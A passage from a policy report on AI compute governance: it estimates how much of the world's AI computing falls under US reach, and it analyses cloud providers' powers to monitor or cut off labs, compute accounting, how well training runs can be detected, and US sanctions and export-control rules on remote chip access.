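| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (location) or Europe (operator) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 132 |

The European Union has 27 AI regions, one more than the United States. But European companies operate only six AI regions in total, so American or Chinese companies run at least 21 of those in the EU. American companies operate 87 regions. At most 26 of these are in the United States, so at least 61 are abroad, which is 58% of all the AI regions outside the United States.

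The zero in the table results from the study's method, which included no provider from outside the United States, China and Europe and so could not have found a Korean, Japanese or Indian operator. Under its strictest test, which requires domestic data centres operated by domestic companies, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign. South Korea fails that test, although SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were about to supply the country's leading labs. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets, and counting them would change the result for South Korea.

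A count of regions also treats a site with a few hundred chips as equal to one with tens of thousands. In the 2023 census, China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 against 22. But eight of the world's nine regions with H100s were American, and China had none. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that American regions probably also had more chips of any given type. The cloud companies keep these numbers secret. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* recommends the method to governments because the data are public and cheap to collect, but it names the lack of chip numbers as the method's main limitation.

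The standard for "suitable for training" is also low. In the 2023 version, the 13 OECD countries that met it were those where a customer could rent an A100 or better. A country could qualify with one region and a small stock of three-year-old chips, too few to train a model like Falcon-180B. So the newer study's count of 24 countries doesn't mean a lab could develop a frontier model in each of them.

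On the chips themselves there is less to dispute. Nvidia designed most of them, and factories in Taiwan made nearly all of those.

### Weighing the sites by money

Richardson and colleagues dealt with the problem of size by weighting each data centre by its reported investment. Their team searched for projects in 193 countries, found 775 in 123 of them and recorded $360 billion of existing and planned spending. Richardson and colleagues give these shares:

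| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the recorded projects, but those projects make up nearly half the total value. American companies were the only operators with recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Only five countries had recorded investment from both.

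The much-quoted estimate of American reach combines the 48% with another figure. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts 54% of the world's capacity in the United States, where the US government has territorial authority. American companies operate 48%, by value, of the 46% that is abroad, so the total is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or 76%. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead gives 80%. Reach here means only that the US government has a legal basis for a claim.

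The weakest input is the 36% of value abroad with no known operator. The formula counts all of it as non-American, which surely makes the estimate of the American share too low. If the unknown operators are American as often as the known ones, the American share is 75% abroad and 89% in total. Richardson and colleagues write that 52% of the value abroad "does not use U.S. operators", but 36 of those 52 points have no known operator, so they have established a non-American operator for only about 16%.

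On the other hand, the estimate of the American share could be too high, because Chinese companies and agencies publish little about their computing and the team may have overlooked a lot of it. If a quarter of all capacity outside the United States is missing from the dataset and Chinese companies run all of the missing part, the American share abroad falls from 48% to 36%, and the total to 71%.

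The 54% isn't quite the right figure either. The formula applies it to all computing, but the title of Synergy's release refers to hyperscale data centres, where American companies are especially strong. Lowering the 54% by one percentage point lowers the total by about half a point.

| Assumption | American share abroad | American share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Every unknown operator is American | 84% | 93% |
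| Unknown operators resemble the known ones | 75% | 89% |
| As published: no unknown operator is American | 48% | 76% |
| As published, but a quarter of foreign capacity is missing and Chinese | 36% | 71% |
| The same, and only 45% of world capacity is on American soil | 36% | 65% |

A project's value is a rough measure of its computing capacity, because land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others, and large buyers pay less per chip. Many projects had no published value, so they add nothing to the weighted total. That may be why foreign operators from outside the United States and China have 12% of the projects but 0% of the value. Hyperscalers tend to announce how much they are investing, so weighting by value probably favours American operators.

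The shares count planned sites in full. This distorts them only if American plans fail at a different rate from others, and nobody has established whether they do. But a quarter of the projects in France and the Netherlands did report setbacks such as delays or cancellations, as did 27% in Ireland and 30% in Malaysia.

Another problem is deciding who counts as an operator. The team's starting list of American operators included Equinix, which mainly rents out data centre space to other companies. The researchers checked each case by hand, but they could still have counted a local cloud company as American when Equinix was only its landlord.

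The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the Korean contest and Mistral's own data centres in France. Richardson and colleagues had already noticed large investments in South Korea, India, Taiwan and South Africa with no American or Chinese operator they could identify. The evidence from the labs suggests they were right about South Korea.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company owns, rather than using money as a stand-in. It draws on chip makers' accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts the counts into the equivalent number of H100s. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, even though governments were announcing sovereign computing projects throughout that period.

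Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would add around half a percentage point. One estimate puts the number smuggled in 2024 at a little over 100,000. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million.

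The 71% doesn't confirm the 76%, because the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, which suits the question of who can cut off a lab, but it doesn't track where the chips are. Its count also includes chips that no outside lab could rent, such as Meta's.

The 71% figure is a minimum for American reach because it leaves out smaller American owners such as CoreWeave and foreign-owned chips in the United States. The maximum is about 95%, since Chinese companies own the rest. Both the published 76% and the corrected 89% fall within that range. The lowest figure in the table of assumptions, 65%, is below it and can probably be dropped.

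A share of 90% would still leave a lot of computing out of reach. One percent of the world's total is equivalent to 200,000 H100s, more than the largest cluster in Barnett's estimate for a frontier model. Those chips belong to many owners and don't form one machine, so most labs couldn't use them for a single run, though Upstage needed only 480 chips.

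## What a cloud provider can see and do

A cloud provider knows who rents its machines and how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and it can cut off a customer's access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI labs through these powers, much as they fight money laundering through banks. It gives providers four roles. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about customers and their usage. As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether it is running the kind of job it declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers that break the rules.

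The proposal concerns safety rules, but a government could use the same powers for other purposes, such as holding back a foreign lab. Heim and colleagues judged what is technically possible from providers' privacy policies and interviews with six companies. The policies included those of CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Microsoft, which have all supplied Mistral. They rated record keeping and account suspension as highly feasible, since providers already do both, and detecting a large training run as "likely feasible". Providers cannot currently check what data a lab trains on, or which model it runs, without looking at the customer's code or data.

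### From keeping records to ending the contract

The table lists a provider's powers from weakest to strongest. The speeds it gives are based on how the machines work. A contract may slow the provider by requiring notice, but labs and providers rarely publish those terms.

| Power | Effect on a training run | Effect on a served model |
|---|---|---|
| Record usage | None | None |
| Check identity | May delay the start by days or weeks | May delay the launch, little effect afterwards |
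| Set terms of use | None until the provider enforces them | None until the provider enforces them |
| Refuse or delay capacity | The current run continues, the next one starts late or is smaller | None until demand outgrows the machines |
| Suspend the account | Stops within minutes | Goes offline within minutes, until the lab starts a copy elsewhere |
| End the contract | Stops for good when the notice period ends | The lab can move the model before the notice period ends |

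A cloud provider records usage for billing, and it needs those records to use its other powers well, though recording alone does not stop a customer from doing anything. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer can hardly falsify how many chips it rented and for how many hours, though it can fake a name or an internet address.

Identity checks, known in banking as know-your-customer rules, mostly affect customers that want to conceal who they are. CoreWeave, for example, already knows that Mistral is its customer and uses Mistral's name in its advertising. A check that includes a customer's ultimate owners could uncover a lab renting through a shell company. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, writes that US cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government. A bill described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) could lead to such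 a duty.

These checks work less well for serving models than for training them. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large customers who book long training jobs with the many small, often automated requests that a served model receives. Critics also consider know-your-customer rules for cloud providers incompatible with privacy law, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Heim and colleagues answer that European data protection law mainly covers individuals, whereas their scheme concerns a few large companies. That is a good answer for a lab like Mistral, but it wouldn't justify checking every foreign customer of every American cloud.

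A provider can also set conditions in its terms of use, such as requiring a lab to notify a government before starting a very large training run. These conditions work only if the provider is willing to suspend customers who break them, and a large customer can refuse to sign.

A provider that refuses a lab new capacity can blame a chip shortage, which is usually believable. The refusal doesn't disrupt the lab's current training run, but the lab must start its next one later or on fewer chips. If its rivals double their computing every year, a six-month wait leaves the lab with about 70% of the computing, relative to theirs, that it would otherwise have had.

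The provider's most important power in an emergency is to suspend the lab's access, which its staff can do through the same software that granted it. Even when a customer rents "bare metal" servers, on which it installs all the software itself, the provider still controls the network. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, compare this with the export of chips. A government can choose which country a chip first goes to but has no direct control over where it goes next, while a cloud provider can restrict access by country for as long as it runs the service.

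How much a lab loses in a suspension depends on where it keeps its checkpoints, the saved states from which it can resume a run. If they are only in the provider's storage, the lab could lose access to months of work. Copying them elsewhere protects against this and takes little time. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, one terabyte takes about 13 minutes. A full checkpoint can be about seven times the size of the finished weights, so copying one for a model with a terabyte of weights would take about an hour and a half. A lab that does this every night loses at most a day of training, plus the time it needs to find another cluster.

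A provider can also take milder steps. Heim and colleagues mention switching off a single job, reducing the number of chips a customer can use and charging a fine. A provider could probably also stop a lab from training models without stopping it from serving them to users. Training depends far more than serving on fast links between servers, so the provider could throttle traffic on those links. This would help under a restraint agreement that banned large training runs but let people keep using existing models.

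Ending the contract is more final than a suspension but gives the lab more warning. If a training run has 20 days left and the notice period is 30 days, the lab can finish it. The lab can also move its data and weights out, which a sudden suspension might prevent.

### Working out the size of a run from the bill

A provider can estimate the size of a training run without seeing any of the lab's code. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The calculation is

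FLOP = number of chips × peak rate of each chip × utilisation × seconds.

The peak rate is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that rate the job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. For large training runs, 40% is a reasonable assumption.

The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The GB300 reaches about 2.5 × 10^15 in the same format. With 3,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak rate, the cluster does 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

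| Cluster, at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 H200 | 9.6 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 13,800 GB300 | 20 hours | 8.4 days | 84 days |

The second row uses the number of chips that Mistral financed for its site near Paris. A single run using all of them would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP within a day and reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three months. Such a run is unlikely because the site also serves users. American developers had to report runs above 10^26 FLOP under an executive order that the US government rescinded in January 2025.

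Three of the four quantities in the formula are in the provider's billing records or on the chip's data sheet. The fourth, utilisation, is uncertain if the provider doesn't measure it. The 96 days on 3,000 H200s could mean 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation or 1.25 × 10^25 at 50%. The maximum, at 100%, is 2.5 × 10^25. Calculating the maximum lets an inspector clear a customer without estimating utilisation. For instance, 3,000 H200s need at least about 3.9 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, even at 100% utilisation.

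The figure used for a chip's peak rate can also be wrong. Both chips work about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which some labs use for much of their training. Data sheets often print a figure twice as high again, which assumes a shortcut that few training runs can use. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This implies a peak rate of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, two-thirds of the H100's rating. At the full rating and the same utilisation, 38,000 chips would be enough. A treaty that set its limits in FLOP would have to fix such conventions in advance, or a lab and its inspectors could honestly disagree by a factor of two.

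The result also covers everything the customer did on those chips. A lab that used 10^25 FLOP may have trained one large model, trained ten small ones, or answered users' questions.

### Telling training from serving

To find out what kind of job a customer ran, a provider can look at how the machines behaved. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and sends a lot of data between servers, but exchanges little with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate in telling AI jobs of different designs apart. They warn that researchers mostly develop such tools using jobs they run themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. They also think that even a 5% error rate may be too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

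In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described such classifiers as undemonstrated against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 162 kinds of job on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine simple readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they tried to disguise training as something else and improved the classifier in response. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds it had not encountered before.

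This is encouraging for inspectors, but the largest tests used only eight chips. The overall figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because about 3% of the jobs that were not training triggered a false alarm. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The classifier would catch nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the others, so most of its alarms would be false. The provider would need to question the customer about each alarm.

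The test also assumes that cloud customers can't tamper with the readings. That assumption is doubtful on bare-metal servers, where the customer controls the operating system, and the provider may have to rely on what it can measure from outside, such as electricity use and network traffic. A landlord such as EcoDataCenter, which will house Mistral's own machines in Sweden, will presumably see little beyond electricity use.

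Mistral announces its models, so cloud providers do not currently need a classifier to find out that it trains them. Classifiers would become important under an agreement that gave labs a reason to lie about training models.

### Splitting a run between providers

A lab can hide the size of a training run by dividing it. For example, if the law requires providers to report every run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a lab that wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP on H200s could split the run into parts too small to require a report.

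| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Days at each provider | FLOP each provider can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 3,000 | 96 | 10^25 |
| Three providers, one after another | 3,000 | 32 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Three providers at the same time | 1,000 | 96 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

When the lab splits a run across three providers, none of them has anything to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think the easiest way to avoid reporting is to split the run in time, because the lab only has to move a checkpoint from one cluster to the next. A provider may still notice from the speed of the work. A cluster of 3,000 H200s would pass the reporting threshold in 48 days, so a provider that records the rate of compute use as well as the total knows that the customer could have done a reportable run. Heim and colleagues recommend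 recording both for this reason.

Running the parts at the same time also hides the rate, but the clusters must then exchange updates over the internet. Seferis and Fist note that experiments with such training had used as few as 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a more worrying example, INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on clusters that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A lab could lengthen the gaps further to make the pattern harder to spot.

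Seferis and Fist are nevertheless optimistic. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier training run, that each company knows its customers, and that all of them report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Somebody could then add up the parts of a run split between companies. They don't expect to stop every evader, but would be satisfied if evasion made a run take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives a less optimistic assessment, because work on identity checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly.

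The optimistic case depends heavily on where the threshold is. Heim and colleagues argue that if it lies just above the size of today's largest models, a lab that wants a model ten times larger must find more than ten providers with huge clusters, and there aren't that many. The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below that level. A lab can reach it in 96 days with 300 H200s, and many companies can rent out 300 chips. The draft would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s under monitoring, so there should be records of every part of a training run split across providers. But somebody would have to collect them from hundreds of firms, some of them in countries that don't trust each other.

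Using several providers isn't suspicious in itself. Mistral has rented from CoreWeave and Microsoft while building its own sites, for ordinary business reasons. The US government could demand an American provider's records, and the French government a French provider's, but nobody independent keeps records for the chips that Mistral runs itself. Heim and colleagues worry about this last case because a lab that is its own provider has a strong incentive to report falsely. They suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A government could also question the lab directly, as the CMA did with Mistral.

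### What a provider can't do

None of these powers lets a provider choose a lab's research. A provider can refuse to host a large language model, but it can't make the lab build a medical model or a safer language model instead.

A provider may also see very little of what happens inside a job. Large providers promise not to look at customers' code and data except to maintain the cluster or when the law compels them. Some newer chips support confidential computing, which protects data even from the company that runs the machine. A lab could also use it to prove a single fact, such as which tests it ran on a model, without revealing anything else, though Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tried this in commercial use. Forcing providers to break such protection would meet legal resistance. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, compares it to the old debate about backdoors in encryption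 and sees serious problems under the US constitution's protections of privacy and free speech. But encryption doesn't protect a lab from being cut off, because the provider can stop a job without reading it.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, but it can't reliably block one of the customer's models without affecting the others, because it can't see which model is running.

A provider can't recall weights that have left its machines, and once a lab has published them, even the lab can't withdraw them. *Beyond Training* cites an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run them almost anywhere. The argument holds for finished models, but the lab still needs a large cluster to train its next one.

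### Whether money adds control

Providers often invest in the labs they supply, and investing may give them a say in the research that supplying alone would not. Competition authorities have examined this more closely than anyone else. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control over a company. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect the company's policy, including its strategic direction. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, which means legal control.

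In May 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft did not have even material influence over Mistral. It considered votes and board seats, the commitment to use Azure, the agreement to distribute Mistral's models and the prospect of joint research. Microsoft had no board seat and no veto, and its €15 million investment was an eighth of a bond issue in which Nvidia had also invested. The CMA asked whether the computing contract made Mistral so dependent that Microsoft could influence its commercial policy. Signs of this would be an exclusive contract, limits on how the lab may sell its technology, or a duty to ask for the supplier's consent. The CMA found no such dependence, because Azure supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing and the contract did not require Microsoft's consent to Mistral's decisions.

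Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, criticised the dependency test as so vague and broad that it casts suspicion on almost any investment. The test is also too narrow for judging who can stop a lab. The CMA asked whether Microsoft could steer Mistral, but a supplier that cannot steer a lab may still be able to switch off its training. CoreWeave, probably Mistral's main supplier, was in that position, but the CMA was not reviewing its contract.

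Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was much closer. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion, held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and was for years its only supplier of computing. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, and a high level of it by 2025, but not de facto control. OpenAI still decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but later described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The published decision leaves out the details.

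The events of November 2023 show the extent and limits of this influence. OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no vote, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft beforehand. But Microsoft had enough money and computing to take on the whole lab. Two days later it announced that it had hired Altman, and it then offered jobs to any of his staff who wanted to follow. Most of them threatened to go, and within four days of the dismissal OpenAI announced his return.

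Exclusivity probably gave Microsoft more power than its shares did, since OpenAI could not use another supplier without Microsoft's agreement. That power weakened as OpenAI's needs grew. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity, which lets OpenAI go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft doesn't supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. When the CMA ruled out de facto control, it gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft's computing.

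A provider with enough money can also hire away a lab's staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired part of the staff of Inflection, an American lab, under an arrangement that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated as a merger, according to Linklaters. The CMA cleared the arrangement that September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). For a lab's home state, such a deal could be worse than a suspension of service, because a lab can replace a computing cluster more easily than its researchers.

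Cloud credits, which a provider may offer in place of cash, create a different kind of dependence because the lab can spend them only on that provider's machines. If the provider closes the account, a lab with €100 million in credits loses its computing and the money to replace it at the same time, while a lab with €100 million in cash can look for another cluster. An analyst should therefore ask how much of an investment the lab received in cash.

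## What the provider's government can order

CoreWeave could suspend Mistral's account within minutes, but the US government can use that power only if a law lets it direct the company. American law allows several kinds of order. Investigators can order a provider to hand over a customer's stored data. Sanctions bar a provider from any dealings with a named customer. Export controls require a licence for shipping advanced chips abroad, and since November 2026 they have also covered some remote use of those chips. The European debate about American clouds has mostly concerned orders for data, which can't stop a lab from training models.

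| Order | What it does | Main US law | Could it stop a French lab's run on an American cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Gives investigators a copy | CLOUD Act (2018) | No |
| Sanctions | End all dealings with a named party | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Yes, at once |
| Export control on chips | Blocks new shipments without a licence | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | No, but it could stop the next one |
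| Export control on remote use | Blocks chips for data centres that serve certain customers | The same act, through the November 2026 rule | Not as the rule stands |

### Orders for data

The CLOUD Act grew out of a 2013 US warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under US jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is.

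Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, usually in a criminal case. The act gives providers a special procedure for objecting when disclosure would break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign. If the customer is in a country without an agreement, the provider has to rely on an older practice, in which American judges weigh the foreign state's interests against those of the United States.

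An order to hand over a lab's stored data could expose the lab's most valuable secrets, since that data can include its code and checkpoints. If the lab encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider can hand over only the encrypted version. Either way, the lab still has its copy and the training run continues.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. Under oath, he said he could not, and added that it had never happened. Campaigners for European clouds have quoted his answer ever since. It is good evidence that a subsidiary in Paris can't shield data from an order to its parent, but not of how likely a provider is to cut off a lab, because the question was about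 access to data.

### Sanctions

Sanctions are the most direct way for the US government to stop a European lab's training run. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad, and the Treasury can then list people and companies for sanctions. American companies must freeze a listed party's property and stop serving it. A wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury often allows some weeks to wind down existing contracts, but it doesn't have to. Courts seldom question whether the emergency is real.

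If the US Treasury put a Paris lab on its sanctions list, CoreWeave would have to stop serving it from Sweden as well as from Texas. A Swedish subsidiary might claim that the order didn't cover it, since most US sanctions programmes bind American companies and their foreign branches but not their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. That claim wouldn't help the lab much if the subsidiary needed software and staff from its American parent, because the parent could not lawfully provide them.

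Sanctions would also affect machines that no American company operates, though these would keep running for a while. Microsoft would have to stop paying Mistral for capacity, and Nvidia would have to stop supporting the chips Mistral uses. Even Mistral's European and Japanese lenders might refuse new loans, because large banks need access to dollars and tend to avoid sanctioned borrowers.

The emergency act exempts "informational materials" such as films and publications. Partly for that reason, two federal courts blocked a 2020 Trump administration order that would have forbidden American companies to host the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law against hosting TikTok unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A lab could argue that its published weights are also informational materials, but that argument would be harder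 to make for rented chips.

A government might prefer a milder measure, such as adding the customer to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But listing doesn't by itself oblige a cloud company to cut the customer off. For most of the history of cloud computing, American regulators have treated renting out a computer as different from exporting one.

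### Why renting was not exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued an advisory opinion on cloud computing in January 2009. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the opinion held that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. The reasoning is that when a customer in another country uses a server over the internet, the server hasn't moved and the customer hasn't received any controlled software or technology.

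The opinion mattered little until the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia or the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned that providers might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The controls still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

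BIS does control the chips themselves according to the buyer's nationality. The legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore, but not to a Singaporean company with Chinese customers.

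### The quotas of the Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where large amounts of AI computing capacity could be built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. The first contained the United States and 18 allies, including France, Sweden, Japan and South Korea. The last contained China and the other arms-embargoed countries, which would get almost nothing. Most of the world was in the middle group, including Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates and several EU members, such as Poland.

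The quotas were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

| Chip owner | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| American or allied operator with a "universal" authorisation | At most 25% of its AI computing outside the first group, and at most 7% in any one country there; American operators keep at least 50% at home | Depends on the operator's size |
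| Company from the middle group with a "national" authorisation | A ceiling that rises each quarter | Up to about 320,000 over two years |
| All other large buyers in one middle-group country together | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| One small buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 |

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes the last limit and notes that a buyer could reach it through any number of shipments. A middle-group country could double its national quota by signing an agreement with the United States.

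An American hyperscaler with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them (50%) in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 (7%) in Singapore. These limits would have given Washington direct control over how much computing American companies placed near a foreign lab. Little would have changed for a lab in France or Sweden, since neither country had its own quota. An institute in Abu Dhabi would have depended on the 7% that each American operator could place in the Emirates, the country's national quota or a special authorisation.

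The rule also placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A lab from outside the allied group that trained such a model in an American data centre could have needed a US licence to move the weights to its own country. This is the only provision that would have given the provider's government formal control over a finished model.

BIS never enforced any of the rule. According to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, exporters would have had to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025. A few days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. American companies and several allied governments had objected to the quotas.

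Meanwhile, the House of Representatives passed a bill to change the statute, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips as well as their shipment. It then went to the Senate's banking committee. It had evidently not become law by mid-November, because Wiley describes the 2009 position as in force until BIS narrowed it with a new rule that month.

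### The rule of November 2026

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights. It also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any overseas data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies from Group D:5 or Macau. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

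The rule attaches the condition to the chip and still doesn't treat renting as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, when it ships the chips, that a data centre will use them for such customers. Under export law, changing an item's use within a foreign country can count as a transfer. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a large Chinese customer therefore needs a licence too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an owner that took no part in the original sale.

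The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 counts for 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The newer GB300 counts for about 40,000 at its 16-bit speed and more at its 4-bit speed, so 300 or fewer would be enough. The clusters in the next table are there to compare size, and none of their labs comes from an arms-embargoed country.

| Cluster | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
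|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty allows outside monitoring | 0.25 million | 0.02 |
| 480 B200s, used by Upstage in Korea | 17 million | 1.4 |
| 4,096 A100s, used for Falcon | 20 million | 1.7 |
| 13,800 GB300s, financed by Mistral | 550 million | 46 |

A customer renting 758 H100s, just under the American threshold, could reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's cap on training, in about 39 days at 40% utilisation. Reaching 10^25 would take more than a year. The threshold would therefore keep a Chinese lab from training a frontier model on one rented cluster, but it would be much too high to enforce the treaty.

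The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites whose networks let them share work as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and perhaps to keep the machines that serve customers from the embargoed countries separate. A Chinese lab might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected firms. It would then have to split its training run between them, which is technically difficult, and each firm would have to investigate who owned its customer.

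Some details make the control less strict. BIS will review applications case by case, with no announced presumption of refusal, and it exempts the commercial recommender systems that shops and social networks use. The licence requirement applies to exporting a chip, re-exporting it or transferring it within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap.

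The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, though news reports differ on the date. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that it would take effect 90 days after publication. The 90 days, which end on 17 February 2027, are the time that data centres already serving such customers have to obtain a licence if they want to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a data centre that must replace its chips every few years, even though the restrictions would leave its installed chips running.

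The legal status of those older arrangements is disputed. Garekar reports that before November it was not illegal for data centres in South-East Asia to sell computing to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about such arrangements in the new rule "contestable". Wiley's account of the 2009 opinion supports the data centres' position, at least where they bought the chips for themselves and broke no other control.

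BIS had already used licences to influence whom a foreign operator serves. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China only if the buyer screens its customers and blocks remote access by prohibited parties. The United States can thus instruct a company over which it has no authority based on nationality, as long as the company wants more chips.

### Whether the rule favours American clouds

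The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling to China unusually high in those countries. Exporters do not need the licence if they report the shipment and the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States.

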